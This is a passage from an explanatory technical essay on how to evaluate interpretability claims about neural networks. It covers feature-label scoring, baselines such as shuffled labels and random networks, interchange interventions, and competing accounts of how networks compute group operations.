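The experts' finer distinctions were much less reliable. When Kim and colleagues averaged F1 across the categories, individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the score-based rule's 0.36, mostly because the classifier extended their judgements poorly. Combining all three experts raised the score to 0.62. One of the researchers had settled the reference answers with help from a language model, so these scores measure agreement with that person's reading of the categories. The researchers also acknowledge that features with several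 clear subjects may need their own category, separate from noisy activation.

### Scoring features without labels

Another way to separate the two kinds of failure is to test the feature before anyone labels it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that a feature can be interpretable even if no short phrase captures it, as long as a person can grasp the pattern well enough to recognise new cases.

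They test this with intruder detection. A person or language model sees five passages with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The person or model tries to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Largely the same features were easy or hard for the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. The researchers also tried a faster method that uses a small text-embedding model to measure how similar the activating passages are, but its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48.

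When a label scores badly, intruder detection can help show why. If people easily find the intruder, the label is probably at fault. If they can't, a better label may not exist. However, intruder detection can't show how broad a label should be. Someone shown "mother", "uncle", "cousin", "aunt" and "quickly" could reject "quickly" because it isn't a kinship word or because it isn't a noun. If the intruder were "table", only the first reason would apply, so near misses matter here too.

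### Labels that list their examples

Penalising breadth too heavily creates the opposite problem, a label that only lists the words on which the feature was active. Such a label can be nearly perfect on the passages used to write it, as a record of past activations would be. Generation scoring won't detect this problem either, because the model will write passages containing the listed words.

Testing on new text reveals the low recall of a label that lists only a few words, but a label with a long list can still score well. Suppose a label in the invented example lists 50 words and fits 95 of the 100 active tokens and 5 inactive ones. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95, so it beats "kinship words", which has an F1 of 0.82.

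The list may be the more accurate description if the feature responds to some kinship words but not to others. But the list treats each of the 50 words separately, so in Kitcher's terms it gains accuracy by adding patterns.

None of the scores described here penalizes this. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current methods ignore a label's length, and they intend to include it in future ones because shorter labels are generally more useful. For now, they ask the labelling model to be concise and not to focus on giving examples of important words. The formula Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to measure how hard an explanation is to vary would penalize each extra word, because a longer list is a more complex explanation.

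## Comparing the score with what no explanation would earn

A high score supports a label only if something with no explanatory content would have scored lower. For example, a score of 0.84 on a fuzzing test gives a label little support if someone could score 0.97 without reading the label.

Researchers call an empty rival of this kind a baseline. Three baselines are useful for feature labels, and each takes away something different:

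- **Explanation-free rules** ignore the label and answer from the way researchers built the test.
- **Shuffled labels** keep the test and the scorer, but replace each label with one written for another feature.
- **Random networks and dictionaries** keep the whole procedure, but apply it where training has taught the network or the sparse autoencoder little or nothing.

### Counting the marks

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for explanation-free rules in public test data. The main set was 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features with their labels and scores. In a typical run, a language model judged the marked tokens in 25 short passages, and the feature was active in 20 of them and inactive in five.

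The language models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. A rule that only counts the marked tokens reached 0.969. It works because of how the software places the marks:

1. In each active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
2. It then counts the tokens in these passages on which the feature is active at all, including those below the 30% threshold. It averages this count over the passages and rounds up to get a number, n.
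3. In each inactive passage, it marks n tokens.

Inactive passages therefore tend to have more marks, averaging 3.6 against 1.9 for active passages. The rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. For one feature, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right.

The rule has the advantage of being given n. Chen also tried a version that has to infer n, by answering "no" for the passages with the most marks in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On a small set of 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the rule given n led by a wide margin (0.981 against 0.794), but the lead of the version without n (0.837) could be due to chance.

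Neuronpedia stores the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the public code. The code also shuffles the passages in an order that depends on n, and it reproduced the stored order in all 2,030 runs Chen checked. This is good evidence that the number of marks in the inactive passages is right. For the active passages, Chen could check the 30% threshold only against the code.

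Simulation tests contain cues too. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so 91% of the active passages peak on the middle token. On 49 features, a rule that predicts activity only on the middle token had a correlation of 0.72 with the true activity. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached only 0.48 with the real labels.

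OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting that a neuron is active throughout those five passages and inactive elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue, but the comparison still shows that 0.160 is low for this data.

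### Removing the cue

A scorer can do worse than an explanation-free rule and still rely on the label. To test whether the language models used the marks, Chen compared active passages within the same run. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a passage if its middle token was unmarked. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Neither model was less likely to accept active passages that happened to have n marks.

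A more direct test is to remove the cue. Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½ (1 + D)

Here D measures how differently the software marks active and inactive passages. It is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. For example, the current version of delphi, an open-source scoring library, marks the same position in every inactive passage but in only 4.3% of active ones. D is therefore at least 0.957, and a rule based only on whether this position is marked scores ½ (1 + 0.957), or about 0.98.

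Matching the marks makes D zero or close to it. Each inactive passage receives the marks of an active passage of the same length, so the marks no longer reveal which passages are active. On the 500 GPT-2 features, matching reduced the counting rule's score from 0.969 to 0.499. Chen also ran Llama 3.1 70B on both versions of the test. It scored 0.861 with the original marks, and matching them changed its score by only 0.001.

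Llama scored nearly the same with matched marks as it did on the original test. This was far above what a rule using only the marks could score, so Llama had not been relying on them. The original test couldn't show this, because a rule that ignored the label scored higher than Llama.

### Shuffled labels and a two-part condition

Beating explanation-free rules isn't enough, because a scorer might use something in the text that no rule on the researchers' list covers. For example, it might say "yes" to any passage with unusual words. Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about a label only if two things are true:

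score with the real label > S

score with a shuffled label ≤ S

S is the best score on the same items from a set of explanation-free rules chosen in advance. A scorer that ignored the label would score about the same with both labels, so it could not meet both parts.

To apply the condition, Chen built new simulation tests for 49 features from ordinary web text. Each test had five 64-token passages in which the feature was active, with the peak at a random position, and usually five random passages. Jev's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 on average when it was given the real label, and at 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. The best rule that always picks the same position scored 0.015. Jev therefore meets both parts of the condition, but the second only narrowly. When S is close to zero, it seems more sensible to test whether the shuffled score exceeds S by more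 than chance.

The tests mixed active and random passages, so part of a score could come from recognising which passages were active. Chen separates this from the part earned by picking out the right tokens within a passage, which accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331. An open model with 8 billion parameters also did better with real labels than with shuffled ones (0.194 against 0.019), so the result doesn't depend on one commercial product.

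If shuffling the labels makes no difference to the score, the problem may be the scorer rather than the labels. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Two small open models of the same type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the real labels, no better than with shuffled ones. The small models were given the same labels as Jev, so they scored low because they couldn't use them.

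Shuffling is good at exposing catch-all labels. "Any word" fits one feature as well as another, so replacing it with the same label from another feature doesn't change the score. But shuffling does little to detect labels that are too broad without being catch-alls. In the invented example of the kinship feature, "nouns" is much too broad, yet it would pass easily because its balanced accuracy was 0.90, while an unrelated label such as "verbs" would score below 0.5.

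A false label that closely resembles the true one is a harder test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes 80 artificial features with three levels of activity: high, middle and zero. Each feature has a correct label and a false one that swaps the high and middle levels. Both labels agree about when the feature is active, so a test with only yes-or-no answers gives no good basis for preferring the correct one. DAME, which accounts for the strength of activity, outperformed a detection test by 0.42 and a version of fuzzing by 0.76 at telling the two labels apart.

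### Do the cues change which features rank highest?

Chen's results are about how high the scores are. They don't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong, because a cue could raise every score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

Chen tested this by ranking the 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and again by its scores on the new ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the cue had changed the order. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the same test reported harm in none of 200 trials in which Chen added a cue to the passages for half of the features. The added cue raised the scores but barely changed the ranking, so it is unclear whether the test would detect a real change in the order.

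Jev's average score was lower on the new passages (0.331 against 0.478), but a further experiment suggests their length was the cause. Using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised scores by 0.084, while centring the peak made almost no difference.

Chen also examined a published comparison of two autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the autoencoder with 131,000 features and 0.73 for the one with 16,000. The counting rule scored slightly lower on the larger autoencoder, so a language model that followed the marks would have narrowed the published gap. Matching the marks changed the gap in Llama's scores by only 0.004. However, Llama's scores slightly favoured the smaller autoencoder with either set of marks, so they did not reproduce the published ranking.

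### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

A label can pass all these checks and still not describe anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the table below, an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network.

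| Version | What it keeps from training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Random weights, original embeddings | The embeddings |
| Random weights and embeddings | Only the mean and variance of each set of weights |
| Step 0 | Nothing, because the developers saved it before training began |
| Noise control | All the weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding |

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label 100 random features, and they scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Scoring by detection gave similar results.

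The noise control helps explain why random networks do so well. It keeps the trained weights but stops a word such as "file" from having a consistent effect on the network's activity, and labels then become almost useless. A random network has learned nothing, but it responds to each token consistently, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "file", and the label "the word 'file'" will be accurate.

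Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of this. Suppose that the input x combines a few active features from a long list z, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes only the directions of the features, and the same few are still active. An autoencoder could therefore recover them from Wx even though W is random. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but in small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result this explains.

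They did find a difference that the label scores missed. For each feature, they measured how its activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on a given token. A feature active only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight kinship words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy is a sign of learning only when the label scores well too.

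The explanations "kinship words" and "the word 'file'" may therefore get the same score for very different reasons. Both can be accurate, but there is no obvious reason for a network with random weights and embeddings to group "mother" with "uncle". A trained network's embeddings may already group them, so a baseline that keeps those embeddings and randomizes the other weights retains some learned structure.

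Other results limit how far the finding extends. As Heap and colleagues note, researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that label scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from untrained ones. Words are a special case because each one is rare and already has a meaning, so features that merely follow the text are easy to label.

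The method of finding features matters too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a network's own dimensions, without an autoencoder, and accepts those that score at least 0.75. None of 175 candidates reached this threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. Scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the three random networks and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones.

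According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results but attributed them partly to the labelling and scoring procedure. The commenter adds that it is unsurprising for autoencoders to learn features of the data instead of the model. Both points fit Heap and colleagues' conclusion that high average scores are not enough to show that a network has learned the features. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

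### Labelling a random dictionary

One can also keep the trained network and restrict what the autoencoder learns. An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder contains the features' directions, which together form its "dictionary". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted ones:

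- **Frozen Decoder**: the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder**: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- **Frozen Encoder**: the weights that determine when a feature is active stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the directions.

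The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the network's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter the network's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without affecting its answers about others.

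| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also labelled 200 random features from each autoencoder and tested each label on 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. Labels for the Soft-Frozen Decoder had an average accuracy of 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. They conclude that none of these measures can certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

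This conclusion is reasonable, but the closest match comes from the baseline that is least empty. The Soft-Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, and a label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder decides. Its directions can also learn more than the restriction suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 0.8 of any particular feature. But a direction can move partway towards one:

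d = 0.8r + 0.6v

Here r is the random starting direction, and v is a trainable direction perpendicular to r. Because this layer has 2,304 dimensions, r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so d can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature.

The Frozen Encoder is a better baseline for labels, because its features activate largely at random. Only about 30% of them had label scores above 0.7, so the scores seem to detect whether the encoder has learned something, even though they barely detect a restriction on the directions. But 30% is still high enough that a few good examples are weak evidence. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a recognisable concept by luck.

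The fully trained autoencoders also beat the restricted ones more often than the word "match" suggests. Across three layers from two language models, they did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues ran the labelling test only once per autoencoder, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 on that test means little. They describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

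Their experiment with artificial data avoids the question of what counts as an empty dictionary, because the true features are known. They generated activity from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

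Random dictionaries are also a useful comparison for other claims. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the directions that autoencoders learn from different random starts. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between these directions was still within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries. An early snapshot can also serve as a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scored autoencoders repeatedly during training and found that scores on some measures got worse.

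### How much the settings move the score

A label's lead over a baseline also has to be larger than the score changes caused by arbitrary choices in the test. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated each choice's share of the variation in scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The largest share for the type of autoencoder was 11%, in detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of text accounted for 50%.

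Which autoencoder scored better also depended on the measure. Two types differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A single test is therefore weak evidence that one type is better than another, or that a trained autoencoder is better than a random one when their scores differ by only a few hundredths.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Averages were much steadier than the scores of single features. Across four collections, average detection scores for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Comparisons between whole sets of features, like those of Heap and colleagues, are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between two labels.

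Van der Ben and colleagues advise researchers who repeat a test with new draws to compare the top-ranked features as well as the scores. They recommend caution if the features from different runs overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. But agreement between runs isn't enough, since the counting rule would beat the language models in run after run. Chen points out that a cue present under every setting adds no variation, so comparing runs can't detect it.

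### Running the baselines in order

It makes sense to start with the baselines that take the least compute. Explanation-free rules need no language model, and shuffled labels need only a second round of scoring. Random baselines take the most compute because researchers have to train new autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single processor to train each one.

| Step | Compare the real label's score with | If the baseline does about as well |
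|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best explanation-free rule on the same items | The test can't show whether the label matters. Match the marks, cut passages at random positions, and score the label again. |
| 2 | Several shuffled labels on the same items | Either the label isn't specific to this feature or the scorer can't use it. Try the scorer on features whose function is already known. |
| 3 | The same baselines on new random draws of passages | The label's lead is unreliable. Use more passages, or compare averages over many features. |
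| 4 | Labels for a random network and for a Frozen Encoder | The label may still be accurate, but its score is no evidence that the network learned the feature. |

If the label outscores the baseline at each of the first three steps, it contains information about when the feature is active. It may still be too broad, so researchers also need to test it on near misses.

The fourth step compares whole sets of features, because a feature in a trained network has no exact counterpart in a random one. To judge a single label, a researcher could search the random network's autoencoder for a feature that the label fits equally well. The search would probably succeed for "the word 'file'". For "kinship words", the researcher would need to find one feature that is active on "mother", "uncle" and "cousin" but not on "table". If a thorough search finds none, the grouping probably comes from training.

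## Testing the claim that many networks run one algorithm

A feature label is a claim about one part of one network. Researchers sometimes make the much broader claim that many networks trained on the same task solve it with the same algorithm, even if they differ in size, design and random starting weights. If that were true, researchers could study one small network closely and apply what they learned to the others.

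To test the claim that many networks run one algorithm, researchers first have to show that any one of the networks runs it. Correct answers are not enough, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Researchers usually change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

### Swapping part of the activity between two inputs

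*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives two pairs of items. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. One algorithm for this task uses two variables, L for whether the first pair matches and R for whether the second does, and answers "true" if L and R are the same.

Suppose we run the algorithm on two inputs, a base and a source, and then run it on the base again with the value of L from the source:

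| Run | First pair | Second pair | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A | B, C | True | False | False |
| Source | D, E | F, F | False | True | False |
| Base with L from the source | A, A | B, C | False | False | True |

An interchange intervention does the same to a network. Researchers run the network on both inputs, copy the part of the activity that stands for L from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. If the network runs this algorithm, its answer should change to "true", which neither input produces without the swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

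To make the swap, researchers need to know which part of the activity stands for L. An alignment map, φ, supplies this. It is a reversible function that turns a layer's list of activations into a new list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for L. The swap then takes three steps:

1. Apply φ to the activity from both runs.
2. Replace the entries for L in the base list with those from the source list.
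3. Reverse φ to get ordinary activations, and run the remaining layers.

Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so particular neurons have to stand for L. A linear map rotates the activations, so L can correspond to directions that combine many neurons. A non-linear map, for which they use a small reversible neural network, can also bend and stretch the activations.

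Researchers rarely know the right linear or non-linear map in advance, so they train one. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the map φ until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts, then measure accuracy on new inputs. They risk choosing the map to make the claim come out true.

### Any algorithm can match any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

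- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
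- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they accept that the second and third can fail in some networks.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. No two inputs produce the same activity, so the map can make every entry of the new list identify the whole input. After a swap, the entry for L identifies the source input and the other entries identify the base input, which together determine the algorithm's answer. To reverse the map, we only need to assign each mixed list a pattern of activity from which the remaining layers produce that answer. There are always enough unused patterns, because there are only countably many mixed lists but uncountably many patterns that lead to any given answer.

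The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

In Kitcher's terms, the claim contains a schematic sentence such as "Z stands for L", and the choice of map sets the filling instructions for Z. The options form nested sets:

{groups of neurons} ⊂ {groups of directions} ⊂ {any part of any reversible function of the activity}

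The claim is most stringent under the tightness condition if Z has to be a group of neurons, and least stringent if the map is unrestricted. With an unrestricted map, we can derive "this network runs algorithm A" for every algorithm that solves the task, so the claim is no more informative about the network than the label "any word" is about a feature.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say a valid explanation of a network must refer to real entities inside it and make testable predictions. The claim fails the second requirement if the map is unrestricted, because the test would then succeed for any algorithm we named.

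### Matching networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that anyone could find them by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for several networks, starting with a three-layer network that was over 99% accurate on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that uses L and R matched much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the two variables are easier to find early in the network. With more flexible, non-linear maps, the algorithm matched almost perfectly in every layer.

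They also tried networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

The results were more striking for four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Maria and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a pen to", where the right answer is "Maria". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second name. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on random versions of all four. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only for the fully trained model.

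The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these random networks. The random networks do show that a trained map can supply an algorithm that the network lacks. This is possible because a random network still preserves information about its input, which is also why feature labels for random networks can score well.

In practice, the maps didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that stores the whole first item instead of L, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit this algorithm almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples but not on 1.28 million, so the map was probably too small. Sutter and colleagues also tested five copies of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random starts, and for one they found no good map even though it had learned the task.

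### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. The best evidence for it comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a particular algorithm, so that they knew the right answer. The task involves three yes-or-no facts, p, q and r, and two algorithms give the same answers:

- **Algorithm 1** works out "p and q" and "q and r", and answers "true" if either holds.
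- **Algorithm 2** works out "p or r", and answers "true" if both this and q hold.

They trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm, and tested each network for both algorithms. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in the second layer, where training had placed the variables.

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear maps | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
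| Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 1 | Perfect | Almost perfect or better |
| Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | About 0.75 | Almost as good as for Algorithm 1 |
| Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 2 | Perfect | Perfect |
| Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 1 | About 0.65 | Perfect |

Tests with linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while tests with non-linear maps barely distinguished the two algorithms. But a score of 0.75 might have looked like partial success if nobody had tested the other algorithm.

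A linear map could miss an algorithm that a network does run if the network stores the algorithm's variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and numbers arranged in a helix. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they can do some of the algorithm's computation themselves.

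Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalize complex ones. The eight-layer map gave perfect results nearly from the start of the 410-million-parameter model's training, and maps with one or two layers eventually did too as the model learned to complete the sentences. The size of map that a network needs may therefore indicate how much of the algorithm the network itself has learned.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and this is the dilemma in their title. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity, and never settled it. Kitcher's theory has a similar gap, because it assigns no weights to its three criteria.

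A third option is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. In the main language-model experiments, the training and test sets shared no sentences but did share names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still gave perfect results and linear maps did reasonably well. The random model's earlier score of 100% therefore seems to have depended on reusing names from the training set.

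Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a general way to compute the variable. In the task with two pairs, the researchers drew new test items at random, and the maps still reached over 80% on random networks. New inputs also didn't help non-linear maps distinguish Algorithm 1 from Algorithm 2.

Each restriction misses some spurious matches, so it makes sense to combine them. Researchers can choose a simple kind of map in advance and test it on inputs with new components. They can then repeat the procedure with a random network and with a rival algorithm that gives the same answers.

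### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even a strict limit on maps may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking that either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" holds.

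Méloux and colleagues searched through groups of neurons and ranges of activation that could stand for an algorithm's variables, instead of training a map. They tested two algorithms and found matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy for both, 159 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, by looking for circuits, or parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. The network had six hidden neurons and contained 85 circuits. Each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

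As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. Many of the explanations may differ only in which neurons they involve. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small random noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

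Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity wasn't enough to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

It is reasonable to accept more than one explanation of a single network. Two accounts might be equally useful for predicting and controlling it, just as physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions. But this doesn't help someone who claims that many networks share an algorithm. If two networks both match two algorithms perfectly, the test gives no more reason to say that they run the same one than that they run different ones.

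### One algorithm for a family of tasks

Some of the most detailed work on shared algorithms concerns tasks from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such that one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition modulo 12, where 9 + 5 = 2. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and we combine two rearrangements by doing one after the other. In these tasks, a network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

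Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all such tasks. It uses a representation, ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the numbers on the diagonal of the result.

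If c is the right answer, the final matrix is the identity matrix, which gives the highest score. For addition modulo n, the matrices are rotations, and the score is:

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Here k is a whole number that determines which representation the network uses. For 9 + 5 on a clock with k = 1, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 2, while 3 scores about 1.7 and 8 scores −2.

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network trained on S₅ in detail. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its output scores, and removing the rest of the variation did not change its loss. The part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) made up only about 11% of the variation in most neurons. But removing this part for the more important representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

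Chughtai and colleagues examined four training runs for each combination of seven groups and two network designs, and concluded that every network used a version of the algorithm. However, the choice and number of representations varied between runs. The evidence therefore supports only what they call weak universality, where networks follow the same principles but differ in detail, and not strong universality, where networks learn the same features and circuits.

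The weak claim is still fairly stringent because, although it leaves ρ unspecified, the mathematics of each group determines the possible choices. S₅ has only six basic representations apart from a trivial one, and each leads to different predictions about the network's weights and output scores.

### Two accounts of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for S₅ and for rearrangements of six objects, but they argue that the networks work out which cosets the answer belongs to instead of multiplying matrices. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every element of a smaller group inside the main one by the same element of the main group. For example, all the rearrangements that put object 5 in first place form a coset in S₅.

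On this account, a neuron adds a number that depends on a to one that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when ab belongs to a certain coset, such as the set of rearrangements that put object 5 first. If the neuron is active, the network can rule out that coset. Knowing which of the 25 pairings of object and position hold is enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

Stander and colleagues tested this by changing the networks in ways that should matter only if the account is right:

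| Change | Average accuracy on S₅ |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both numbers | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% |
| Use the absolute value of the sum instead of setting negative sums to zero | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result is the most telling. On the coset account, any nonzero sum means that ab is outside the coset, but these neurons normally output zero when the sum is negative, which loses some of that information. Taking the absolute value instead preserves it. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement.

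They also argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their own account equally well. For instance, the output scores would show the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found even if the networks only counted how many cosets ab and c share. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the simplest representation, which records whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

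The two accounts also count circuits differently. The same kind of coset circuit can involve one representation in one run and another in the next. On the matrix account, these are two circuits, whereas Stander and colleagues count one because the circuits behave identically. How unified the networks look therefore depends on which kinds we recognise, as with Kitcher's question about projectable predicates.

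Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. In these networks, a representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors. For S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For S₅, they can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, which the matrices permute just as the elements of S₅ permute five objects.

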